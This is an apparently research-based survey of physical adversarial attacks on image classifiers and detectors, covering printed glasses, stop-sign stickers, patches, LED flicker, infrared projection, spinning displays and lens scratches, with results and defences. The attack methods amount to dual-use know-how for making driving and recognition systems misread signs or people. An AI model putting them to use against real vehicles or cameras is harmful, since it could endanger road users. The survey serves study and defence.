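Sharif and colleagues computed a colourful pattern for the front of thick-rimmed glasses, which covered about 6.5 percent of a face picture. They printed the pattern on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real glasses. It had to work on a set of photographs of the wearer. They penalised colours the printer could not reproduce and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera is unlikely to capture accurately.

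Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two networks whose parameters they knew, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. In five of six tests, the network failed to recognise the wearer in at least 97 percent of photographs. In the sixth, it recognised him in every photograph. When he wore larger frames that covered 10 percent of the picture, it failed to recognise him in 80 percent of photographs.

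Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. For four of six randomly assigned targets, the network identified the wearer as the target in 88 to 100 percent of photographs, but for the other two the rate was only 16 percent. When a match required a minimum confidence, two of the higher rates fell to 48 and 75 percent, and both of the low ones fell to zero. All the photographs were taken in a room without outside windows, where the wearers stood at a fixed distance and kept a neutral expression.

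In 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, which does not depend on a particular object the way the glasses depended on one wearer. *AdvScene* credits them with showing that a small printed pattern placed in a scene can make a network give a wrong label of the attacker's choice. Patch designers usually use EOT to average over random positions, sizes and lighting, so one print can work in many scenes. Because a classifier gives an image a single label, the patch has to outweigh everything else in view to change it, which is easier if the patch is conspicuous.

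### Stickers that pass for graffiti

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a perturbation that people would see and ignore. They shaped it like graffiti so that it would "hide in the human psyche". Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E_(x∼X) [ J( f(x + T(M · δ)), y* ) ]

The mask M allows changes only where the stickers will go. The first term penalises the size of those changes, with weight λ. NPS is Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score, which is high for colours that the printer cannot reproduce. In the last term, x is a photograph of the sign, T moves and turns the stickers to match the sign in that photograph, and J measures how far the classifier f is from giving the attacker's label y*. E averages J over all the photographs.

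Athalye and colleagues simulated all the viewing conditions in EOT. Eykholt and colleagues also used real photographs of signs, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, because they thought a simulation might miss some physical effects. To decide where to put the stickers, they first allowed changes anywhere on the sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes where the classifier was most sensitive.

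They tested the method on two classifiers they built. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of American sign with 91 percent accuracy. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, plus the American stop sign, with 95.7 percent accuracy. In the stationary tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone on a car moving at up to 32 kilometres per hour, from about 76 metres away until the car passed it, and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifiers gave the label the attackers had chosen.

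| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 67% | – |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 85% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 88% |
| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73% | – |

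LISA-CNN correctly classified the unaltered signs in every test, so the alterations caused the errors. But 15 photographs are a small sample. Even if the attack's true success rate were 90 percent, it would succeed in all 15 about one time in five.

The attack on the right-turn sign came closest to using a faint perturbation. Eykholt and colleagues raised λ to keep the changes small and altered only the arrow, which looked faded. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "stop" in 11 of the 15 photographs and gave another wrong label in the other 4, though its confidence never exceeded 52 percent. The researchers suggest that small changes sufficed because many warning signs look alike.

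The researchers cropped each photograph by hand, which favoured the attack because the sign sat in the frame as it had in the photographs used to compute the perturbation. When they later cropped the pictures with the black and white stickers semi-randomly, LISA-CNN gave the chosen label in 70 percent of them and some wrong label in 90 percent. GTSRB-CNN gave the chosen label in 60 percent and a wrong one every time. Accurate cropping therefore mattered more for producing the chosen label than for causing an error.

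### The dispute over detectors

A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the sticker study (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates and considered the effect too obvious to need a significance test.

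"Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs" argued that the sticker study, by cropping closely to the sign and resizing the result, removed most of the effects of distance and angle that the attack was supposed to withstand. A detector places its boxes less accurately than such a crop, so the pattern appears shifted and rescaled inside the box, and some detectors also use the area around the sign. The classifiers in the sticker study saw only 32 by 32 pixels, while each of YOLO's predictions draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker probably has more pixels to change.

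Lu and colleagues tested detectors with stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had computed to fool two small classifiers, so the failure may reflect poor transfer between networks as much as any special strength of detectors. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. Two months later, three of them built a sign that did fool one, but it needed an extreme pattern.

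Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues adapted RP2 to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes. The sign stays hidden only if no box has a high enough stop-sign probability to count as a detection, so the attack lowers the highest such probability among all the boxes. Early versions failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so the group added random positions and rotations to the optimisation.

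They also replaced the penalty on the perturbation's size with one on differences between neighbouring pixels. The old penalty had produced pixelated patterns, which worked less well as the camera moved away. The smoother patterns worked at greater distances, as the sampling calculation predicts.

The group filmed a full-size poster of an altered stop sign and a real sign with two rectangular stickers, starting about 9 metres away. They then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the patterns. The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found no stop sign.

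| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attack on YOLO v2 worked in most frames, even outdoors, so taking a majority vote over frames would not have stopped it. The figures for Faster R-CNN are harder to interpret, because the group counted a detection only if its confidence was at least 80 percent. With a lower threshold, more signs would probably have counted as detected. The table of results also has no unaltered sign for comparison, so the detector might have missed some of the signs even without the attack.

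The 9-metre range was also short, since a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour needs more than twice that distance to stop. In poor light, at sharp angles or from far away, the camera recorded little more than the sign's shape, main colours and lettering, and the attack failed. Eykholt and colleagues suggested that an attacker might then have to alter those features, for example by attaching something to the sign's edge to change its outline.

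Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tested a longer approach in *ShapeShifter*. They used EOT in a white-box attack on Faster R-CNN, which first proposes many regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one, so they averaged the attack over all the proposed regions. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

They made three pairs of signs, varying the penalty on visible change to get a strong and a weak version in each pair. One pair was meant to make the detector report a person, another to make it report a sports ball, and the third to cause any error. They photographed the prints indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres. In the table, "any error" includes photographs in which the detector found nothing.

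| Aim | Strong: chosen label | Strong: any error | Weak: chosen label | Weak: any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87% | 93% | 13% | 13% |
| Sports ball | 40% | 93% | 27% | 53% |
| Any error | – | 73% | – | 53% |

The weaker patterns failed more often for every attack goal, and even they were visible. Since the method and the detector were the same, this is fairly direct evidence that making a pattern fainter makes it less effective. The size of the difference is less certain, because the group printed the strong signs on a photo printer and the weak ones on a different machine to save time.

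Chen and colleagues took only the strong signs outdoors. They set each one up beside a real stop sign in a parking lot and drove towards the pair from about 60 metres away, at 8 to 24 kilometres per hour. The detector found the real sign in every frame.

| Aim | Frames | Read as a stop sign | Read as the chosen object | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 160 | 284 |
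| Any error | 367 | 0 | – | 361 |

In the remaining frames, the detector reported an apple and a sports ball together once, and a bird six times. Consecutive frames look much alike, so 1,217 frames from three recorded approaches are less evidence than they seem. Still, the detector missed each altered sign for almost the whole approach while detecting the real sign next to it. This is evidence against the claim that changes of distance would protect a detector, at least when the attacker knows the detector and accepts a visible pattern.

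An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use is less likely to succeed. Chen and colleagues ran their indoor photographs through seven other detectors. Six of the seven detected the sign designed to cause any kind of error in all 15 photographs, and the other detected it in 12. The sign designed to be mistaken for a person evaded detection more often. Three detectors detected it in 4 photographs or fewer, but the other four detected it in at least 11. Chen and colleagues point out that a real safety system would probably not use an off-the-shelf detector like theirs.

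### How patches hold up in recent tests

Making a pattern visible reduces the problem of distance but doesn't remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 30 kinds of patch with a recent phone camera at up to 9 metres, in 540 frames covering different angles and light levels. It measured the detectors' average precision, a score that combines how many objects they find with how many of their detections are right. The score rose from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved away, so the patches did less harm at longer range.

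The patches also worked less well in brighter light. If sensor noise were the main obstacle, brighter light should have helped them, because noise is smaller relative to a stronger signal. But brighter light may have made the people in the pictures easier to detect, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* addresses the loss of detail by building patches from irregular regions of uniform colour, which change less than fine patterns when a camera shrinks them. In tests on image files, its best patch cut a person detector's average precision to 16 percent, compared with 25 percent for an older design and 92 percent for random colours. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect, so a pattern can also be too coarse to work.

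The main physical tests used patches displayed on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures, which avoids differences between prints. The new patches worked better than the older design at most distances from 2 to 9 metres, but all the patches tended to become less effective as the camera moved back. The physical results against detectors other than the one used to compute the patches were too poor to report.

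The patch that works best on image files also may not be the one that works best once printed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compared patches placed on a vehicle with patches placed around it. The surrounding patches were stronger in simulation, but the patches on the vehicle were stronger when printed and used outdoors. Simulating different weather during the optimisation did not help, but penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, as Sharif and colleagues had done ten years earlier, helped a lot.

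Some recent results are more favourable to attackers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches kept consistently high success rates after printing and in real scenes. These results and the less favourable ones can both be right, since patches, detectors and distances vary between studies. Neither kind of result is evidence about faint perturbations, because attackers can change the pixels in a patch by any amount.

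### Whether attackers need a faint change

By 2018 some researchers doubted that invisibility mattered to security at all. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or system where an attacker's only sensible option was a change nobody could distinguish from the original, but found no compelling example. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped to run the first test of printed adversarial images.

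"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) sorts attacks by what the attacker must preserve. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers want the attack to succeed and will tolerate obvious cropping. A spammer can write a message from scratch, as long as it carries the advertisement. Someone trying to evade a face-recognition camera while a guard watches needs to look like an ordinary person, which is a much looser requirement than looking exactly as before.

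For road signs, Gilmer and colleagues argued that an attacker would do better to knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either would hide the sign from any detector, at any angle and in any light, and the attacker would need no knowledge of machine learning. Signs blow over in the wind, and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a car needs to cope with a missing stop sign anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that a car maker should accept worse performance on ordinary signs to resist faint perturbations.

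The argument is strong against treating a small ε as the standard model of a real attacker, but weaker as a reason to ignore faint attacks, because Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable change may let an attacker deny responsibility or keep an attack running longer. A fallen sign also misleads human drivers, and people soon report it. An altered sign that looks normal could keep affecting cars for months without drivers noticing.

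Sharif and colleagues had made a related case for inconspicuous attacks, arguing that an attack people don't recognise as one survives a casual investigation, and that someone wearing odd glasses can plausibly blame the software for failing to recognise them. Such an attack only has to look unsuspicious, which glasses or graffiti can do while being plainly visible. Chen and colleagues thought people would probably notice the changes to their signs, and that a trained observer might even guess their purpose.

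Faintness matters most when the people who inspect an object know exactly how it should look. A maintenance worker would clean graffiti off a stop sign whether or not it was adversarial, but might leave a perturbed sign that looked new. To escape that worker's notice, the perturbation would need very low contrast as well as fine detail, because from 2 metres away the 150-cycle pattern comes to about 7 cycles per degree, well within the range of normal eyesight.

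## Signals that cameras record and people cannot see, 2018 to 2026

A printed pattern reflects visible light, so a pattern strong enough for a distant camera is usually visible to people too. Some researchers therefore used light that a camera records and the eye does not, which doesn't need to be faint. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, simulated a lamp that raised a picture's average pixel value from 85 to 160, levels they chose to match their physical experiments. This 75-step increase is almost 20 times the noise of a small sensor in a dim room, so the camera's settings, the other light in the scene and any filter over the sensor matter far more than sensor noise.

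### How flicker becomes stripes

Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If a lamp's brightness changes during this process, different rows record different amounts of light. Suppose each row starts collecting light 20 microseconds after the row above it, and a lamp flickers 1,000 times a second. Each flicker lasts 1,000 microseconds, so the picture has one bright and one dark stripe every 50 rows. A person sees steady light because the eye blends flicker faster than roughly 50 to 90 cycles a second.

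A long exposure weakens the stripes, because each row adds up all the light that arrives during its exposure. If the lamp's brightness follows a sine wave of frequency f and the exposure lasts t seconds, the share of the stripes' contrast that remains is

|sin(πft)| / (πft)

| Exposure | 1,000 flickers a second (a stripe every 50 rows) | 100 flickers a second (a stripe every 500 rows) |
|---|---|---|
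| 1/2000 s | 64% | Almost 100% |
| 1/750 s | 21% | 97% |
| 1/250 s | 0% | 76% |
| 1/60 s | 2% | 17% |

An exposure of 1/250 second covers exactly four cycles of the faster flicker, so every row collects the same amount of light and the stripes vanish. The slower flicker survives better, but it produces only about two stripes in a 1,080-row image, which gives the attacker little control over the network's input.

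### The coffee mug experiment

Sayles and colleagues used a white-box attack on ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet classifier, to find a flicker pattern that would produce a chosen wrong label. They modelled the photograph as

I = I_amb + I_sig · g(y + δ)

I_amb is the picture under the other light in the room, and I_sig is the picture under the attacker's lamp alone at full brightness. The function g gives the lamp's average brightness while row y collects light. The attacker doesn't know when the camera will take a picture, so the stripes may start at any row, and the offset δ accounts for this. The optimisation used EOT to average over random offsets, viewpoints and colour errors.

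Stripes can tint and darken an object, but they run across the whole picture and can't draw a shape on it, which limits the labels an attacker can produce. Sayles and colleagues first ran a short attack to find wrong labels that stripes produced easily, then aimed for those. They report simulated success rates for three such labels for each of five objects, ranging from 35 percent (a rifle read as binoculars) to 99 percent (a coffee mug read as perfume).

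They then lit a real mug and photographed it with one phone model from various distances and angles. At an exposure of 1/2000 second, the network labelled the mug "perfume" in 84 percent of 167 photographs. At 1/750 second, with a pattern computed for that exposure, it did so in 72 percent of 194. A pattern for another object produced the label "whistle" 79 percent of the time. Without flicker, the network labelled every comparison photograph correctly, so the stripes caused the errors. In a separate test of exposure times, the attack succeeded about 94 percent of the time at 1/750 second or shorter, weakened at longer exposures, and stopped working above 1/250 second.

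The attack also worked better when the lamp was bright compared with the other light. This is hard to combine with a short exposure, because a camera in a dim room usually chooses a long one. Sunlight shortens the exposure but is much brighter than the lamp. The attacker therefore needs a lamp bright enough to be the main light in the scene, so that the camera shortens its exposure in response. Sayles and colleagues had indoor uses in mind, such as a compromised bulb near a smart doorbell. They found that no single pattern worked across a wide range of lighting, so they proposed preparing several and switching between them.

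Someone in the room would see an ordinary lit mug, and the attacker could set the lamp to a constant brightness and leave no trace. The flicker may sometimes be visible, although Sayles and colleagues regard it as invisible by design. Their pattern repeats about once per picture, or about every 31 milliseconds on their phone, and people can see flicker at that rate if it is strong enough. Broad stripes might therefore make the light shimmer noticeably, while a pattern of mostly narrow stripes would not.

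A moving vehicle makes the timing harder. The camera described earlier, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, records a stop sign about 75 rows high from 10 metres away and 15 rows high from 50 metres. At 20 microseconds a row, the shutter crosses the sign in 1.5 milliseconds at 10 metres and 0.3 milliseconds at 50 metres. A lamp flickering 1,000 times a second would put one and a half stripes on the sign at the shorter distance and less than a third of a stripe at the longer one. A faster flicker would fit more stripes on the sign but would need a shorter exposure. The sign also moves to different rows from frame to frame, so the stripes drift across it unless they are synchronised with the camera. *GhostStripe* (2024) applied optical stripes to autonomous driving. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, list it as an attack with synchronised LED arrays, which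 suggests that it addresses this drift.

The simplest defence is an exposure longer than 1/250 second, which defeated the attack on the phone that Sayles and colleagues tested, but longer exposures blur moving objects. For a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, a sign 5 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side moves across the picture at about 1,100 pixels a second. It blurs over 4.4 pixels at 1/250 second and 0.6 pixels at 1/2000 second. In daylight the camera would also need a darker filter or a smaller aperture to avoid overexposure. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would remove the stripes at any exposure, though flicker could still change the brightness or tint of a whole frame. Most cameras have rolling shutters because they are cheaper and allow higher frame rates at high resolution.

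### Why cameras respond to near-infrared light

Human vision fades out at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, but the silicon in camera sensors detects light up to about 1,100 nanometres, with falling efficiency. The red, green and blue filters over a sensor's pixels don't block light in this range well, so it leaks into all three colours. Depending on the sensor, it appears in the photograph as red, purple or magenta.

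Ordinary cameras usually have a filter that blocks infrared light, which would otherwise spoil the colours. Some car makers leave it out. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) says this is because the filter adds cost and makes lane markings and other things harder to see in the dark. It names the Tesla Model 3 as a car without the filter. The researchers tested camera modules and open models, not a production car, so their results apply to a vehicle only if its camera responds to infrared in a similar way.

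### Infrared light on road signs

*Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) described an attack that shines an infrared laser on a traffic sign to create a large spot that only the camera records. According to Zimmer and colleagues, the equipment costs thousands of dollars, and the spot can make a classifier mislabel the sign but can't determine which label it gives. They wanted to control the label, so they projected a pattern of small squares instead.

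Their attack was black-box and used only the probabilities the classifier returned. It started with a random arrangement of squares, replaced some of them at random, and kept the new arrangement if it moved the classifier closer to the target label. In simulated near-darkness, the attack needed 128 queries on average to make the classifier read a German speed limit sign as the lowest limit. For the real tests, they also used EOT to make each pattern withstand changes in angle, distance, brightness and alignment.

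They projected the patterns onto real signs from 2 metres away. In the stationary tests, the camera was usually 4 metres down the road and 2 metres to the side, or 7 metres down the road for the detector. The light falling on the sign averaged 1,000 lux, both in a basement with video lamps and in a car park. In the driving tests, they drove towards the sign from 30 metres away. The stationary columns in the table give the share of ten patterns that worked, and the driving columns give the share of video frames in which the attack worked.

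| Aim | Stationary, indoors | Stationary, outdoors | Driving, 10 km/h | Driving, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as a lower speed limit | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Read as a higher speed limit | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign not detected | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

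The classifiers still read the signs correctly when the lamp shone without a pattern, so the arrangement of the squares mattered, not just the extra light. But ten patterns are a small sample, and all ten would still work about one time in 18 if the true success rate were 75 percent. Causing any wrong label should be easier than causing a particular one, so the lower success rates for causing any wrong label while driving probably reflect differences between runs. Zimmer and colleagues attribute such fluctuations to small changes in the car's path and to testing over several hours.

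In one video from the moving car, the classifier gave the attacker's label in 162 of 163 frames, so a majority vote over the frames would not have corrected the error. As in the sticker study by Eykholt and colleagues, though, the classifier received frames already cropped to the sign.

Daylight is the main limit on the attack, because the lamp adds a fixed amount of light and its share shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. In simulation, a German stop sign was misread as a chosen speed limit 76 percent of the time at 10 lux, 69 percent at 2,000 and 15 percent at 4,000. Full daylight is typically above 10,000 lux even out of direct sun, which can reach 100,000. Headlights matter much less, because regulations limit the light they cast on a sign to about 22 lux at 9 metres. Zimmer and colleagues saw no significant effect from them.

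Passers-by would see an unmarked sign, though they might notice a small box near the road. Infrared lamps with wavelengths close to the visible range can also look dull red to someone looking straight at them in the dark.

### A spinning display that only the camera sees

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) placed infrared lights on a spinning blade in front of a sign. Advertisers use visible-light versions of this display, in which a solid shape appears to hang in the air because the eye merges the lights' successive positions. A camera records the whole shape if its exposure lasts at least one rotation, which is 1/30 second for a display that turns 30 times a second.

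Lengthening the exposure would remove the flicker attack's stripes but help the spinning display, provided the camera also records infrared. In bright daylight, cameras use exposures far too short to capture the display's whole shape, so Kühr and colleagues tested it only indoors and at night.

They chose where to put the display by simulating many positions and counting the errors at each. They then filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign for 30 seconds from each of four distances, using a camera without an infrared filter. The table shows the share of frames that two classifiers misread indoors when the display drew a full circle 30 centimetres across.

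| Sign | Classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop | ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h | ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h | ConvNeXt small | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off and the blade still spinning, both classifiers identified every frame correctly. The display's position also affected the results. When it stood in front of the S on the stop sign, a position not chosen using the simulation, the circle caused ResNet-50 to misclassify 5 percent of frames at 10 metres and ConvNeXt small to misclassify none.

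Kühr and colleagues ran the same recordings of the stop sign through ten more models, including two object detectors. At 5 metres, the circle caused no errors in eight of them and few in the other two. At 20 metres, it fooled eight of the ten in every frame. Faster R-CNN, one of the two exceptions, resisted the circle at every distance. But when the display drew two sectors instead, Faster R-CNN missed or misread the sign in every frame at 20 metres.

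The Illinois group had expected physical attacks to be weakest at long range. But in this attack, distance removes detail from the sign, while the circle stays bright and works without detail. A car would read the sign correctly only at close range, and at 50 kilometres per hour it could not stop within 5 or 10 metres.

At night, with headlights on the signs, the circle fooled ResNet-50 in every frame at all four distances. The two sectors were less reliable against ConvNeXt small, which misread the stop sign in fewer than 1 percent of frames at 15 metres. Kühr and colleagues also drove towards a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h, with a display 15 centimetres across. Over five runs and seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23 to 98 percent. Two classifiers were harder to fool, and the other five misread at least 58 percent of frames in every run.

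The attacker has little control over which error occurs. Many of the misread frames were classified as "no vehicles", a German sign with a red ring around a blank white disc, which is roughly what remains when a bright disc hides the middle of a sign. In the camera's image, the attack is close to covering the sign, as with the bag that Gilmer and colleagues suggested. Unlike the bag, though, the spinning blade looks nearly transparent, and the attacker can switch the lights on for one chosen vehicle. Someone who stopped to look at the sign would still find a device attached to it.

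### Blocking or detecting infrared attacks

An infrared-blocking filter is the most effective defence that either research group describes. Kühr and colleagues filmed the display with and without the filter, using the same type of sensor. Both classifiers misclassified every frame filmed without the filter, but correctly classified every frame filmed with it, at an average confidence of about 93 percent. An attacker can't defeat the filter by changing the pattern, because too little of the infrared light reaches the sensor.

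A filter that blocks infrared light makes a camera see less well in the dark, and car makers can't easily add one to cameras already on the road. How much worse the camera sees probably depends on the car's headlights. Halogen lamps give off a great deal of near-infrared light and white LEDs give off very little, so the filter would block less of the car's own light if it had LED headlights, though it would still block infrared from other sources.

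Software can detect these attacks without any change to the camera. Zimmer and colleagues noticed that their patterns added many small shapes to a sign, so they used a program that divides a picture into regions and flagged signs with too many regions. The table compares this check with smoothing the picture and training on adversarial examples, which are both standard defences.

| Defence | Test data | Attacks that still succeed | Clean signs handled correctly |
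|---|---|---|---|
| None | Simulated | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Smoothing over small areas | Simulated | 61.8% | 96.6% |
| Smoothing over larger areas | Simulated | 67.7% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial training | Simulated | 62.9% | 98.7% |
| Counting shapes, stationary camera | Real photographs | 2.1% | 100% |
| Counting shapes, moving car | Real video | 25.3% | 96.6% |

The check looks far better than the other defences, but it was tested on different data. Zimmer and colleagues also chose how many shapes would trigger an alarm using the same photographs and videos they report results on. They set separate thresholds of 22 shapes for the stationary camera and 9 for the moving car, but a real system would need a threshold before it encountered the sign. An attacker who knew about the check could use fewer squares. That would weaken the attack, since the success rate in one simulated test varied by about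 35 percentage points with the number of squares.

To detect the spinning display, Kühr and colleagues looked for a colour error. Where the display is brightest, their sensor records red, green and blue at their maximum, but just outside that area it records strong red and blue with less green. Their program flagged between 55 and 99 percent of attacked frames, depending on the test, and raised two false alarms in about 27,000 clean frames. Those clean frames came from the same few test scenes, so they don't show how often brake lights or illuminated advertisements would trigger the program. The colour error also varies between sensors, so each camera model would need its own version of the program.

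### Stickers and scratches on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera can leave the scene alone. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly transparent sticker with six small coloured dots over a lens. The dots are far too close to be in focus, so each appears in the picture as a faint, blurred spot. If a dot has colour γ and its opacity at some pixel is α, that pixel changes from x to

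(1 − α) · x + α · γ

For example, a dot of value 20 at 10 percent opacity would darken a pixel from 120 to 110. That change is larger than most of the faint perturbations in earlier sections, but it varies slowly across the picture. The lens cannot produce finer detail from the sticker because, below a certain size, shrinking a dot makes its spot in the picture paler but no narrower.

A sticker on the lens puts the same dots over everything the camera sees, so one pattern has to work on every view of an object. Li and colleagues used a white-box attack on ResNet-50 to choose the positions and colours of the dots so that the network would mistake one kind of object for another, such as a keyboard for a computer mouse. They then filmed real objects through the printed stickers from various angles and distances. Over five videos of 1,000 frames each, the network gave the attacker's label in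 52 percent of frames on average and the correct label in 27 percent. The results include no comparison through a clean lens. On ordinary pictures the network recognised 85 percent of keyboards and 64 percent of street signs, so some of the errors on the videos would probably have occurred anyway. How often the network gave the attacker's label is therefore better evidence that the dots worked than how often it was wrong.

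People looking at the object would notice nothing. Someone watching the video could see the spots but would probably take them for dust, and anyone who inspected the lens could find the sticker. Li and colleagues did not test a defence, but software could probably find the spots by averaging many frames from a moving camera, since the scenery would blur and the spots would stay in place.

A scratch is harder to recognise as an attack. He, Zhuang and colleagues optimised the position and angle of two small scratches on a lens or its protective cover. A headlight or a glint of sunlight turns each scratch into a streak across the picture. The attack targets programs that estimate distance from a single camera. These programs rely on cues such as outlines and shading, which a streak can disturb. The table shows how much the scratches changed a vehicle's estimated distance, as a percentage of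 the true distance, in simulated tests on night scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. A minus sign means that the vehicle seemed closer.

| Program | Random scratches | Optimised to seem closer | Optimised to seem farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

Ordinary wear therefore does some harm, but optimised scratches can do several times as much. On scenes and vehicles not used in the optimisation, but with the vehicles at similar distances and angles, the scratches kept between 24 and 92 percent of their effect. Programs that detect vehicles and locate them in three dimensions were more resistant, with average changes of at most 8.5 percent.

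He and colleagues then filmed an approaching car with two stacked cameras, one behind a scratched cover and the other behind a clean one. The largest errors came at about 20 metres, where in one daytime test the program placed the car about 6 metres too far away. They summarise the shifts as about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres by night. With the car's lights off at night, the same scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2 percent. The attack works only when a bright, compact light appears in the right part of the picture, and it fails if streaks from many other lights hide the intended streak. He and colleagues did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have them.

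A mechanic might mistake the scratch for wear, and a person watching the video would see what looks like glare from a dirty lens. When He and colleagues scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as 2 metres away, even with the other lens undamaged. Whether radar or lidar would correct the error depends on how a vehicle combines its sensors.

Software defences did little better. Removing glare from the picture reduced the error but risked removing real lights and reflections. General image enhancement left some of the effect and sometimes amplified it. Training the distance program on attacked pictures failed when the attacker optimised new scratches against it. He and colleagues conclude that a defence probably has to check the lens itself. Replacing a worn cover would remove the scratch, but someone would first have to look for it or treat ordinary-looking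 damage as a reason to replace the part.

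## Optimising through the real printer and camera, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who computes a perturbation on an image file tunes it to pixel values that a camera will never reproduce. In the 2016 experiment with printed pictures, this mismatch hurt the iterative method more than the fast method. EOT reduces the mismatch by simulating changes of view and colour, but it leaves out much of what a particular printer and phone do to a picture. From 2019, several research groups included the imaging pipeline in the calculation, first by simulating it and later by using the real equipment.

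### A network that imitates a printer and a phone

In *Connecting the Digital and Physical World* (2019), Jan, Messou and colleagues trained a network to turn an image file into an imitation photograph of its printout. They trained it on 200 ImageNet pictures, which they printed on an inkjet printer and photographed with an iPhone 6s. The network was a conditional GAN, in which one network generates imitations while a second learns to tell them from real photographs. They tried both pix2pix, which learns from matched pairs of files and photographs, and cycleGAN, which doesn't need the pairs to line up.

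To attack a picture, they converted it into an imitation photograph, used EOT to compute a perturbation for the imitation, added the perturbation, and printed the result. They reasoned that a picture loses most of its detail the first time it goes through a printer and a camera, so the imitation, which had already lost that detail, should change less. Their measurements only partly support this. When they sent 30 pictures through four rounds of printing and photographing, SSIM fell by 0.31 in the first round and by 0.15, 0.05 and 0.07 in the next three. But the mean squared error rose by about 1,790, 1,390, 1,440 and 230, so the second and third rounds each added about 80% as much error as the first.

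They tested the attack on 102 other pictures, aiming each time for the label that Inception v3 considered least likely. The table shows how the network classified photographs taken from directly in front of the prints.

| Method | ε | Chosen label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0% | 97% |
| Iterative | 30 | 0% | 69% |
| Iterative | 70 | 1% | 45% |
| RP2 | 30 | 55% | 17% |
| EOT | 30 | 78% | 3% |
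| EOT on an imitation photograph (cycleGAN) | 30 | 85% | 0% |
| EOT on an imitation photograph (pix2pix) | 30 | 91% | 0% |
| EOT on a real photograph | 30 | 84% | 2% |

Every attack produced the chosen label every time in the image files, but the ordinary iterative method almost never did in the photographs, even at ε = 70. EOT alone raised the rate in photographs to 78 percent, although it simulated only changes of scale, rotation and position, and the camera barely moved. This is probably because a perturbation has to be fairly coarse to survive those changes, and coarse patterns also survive printing.

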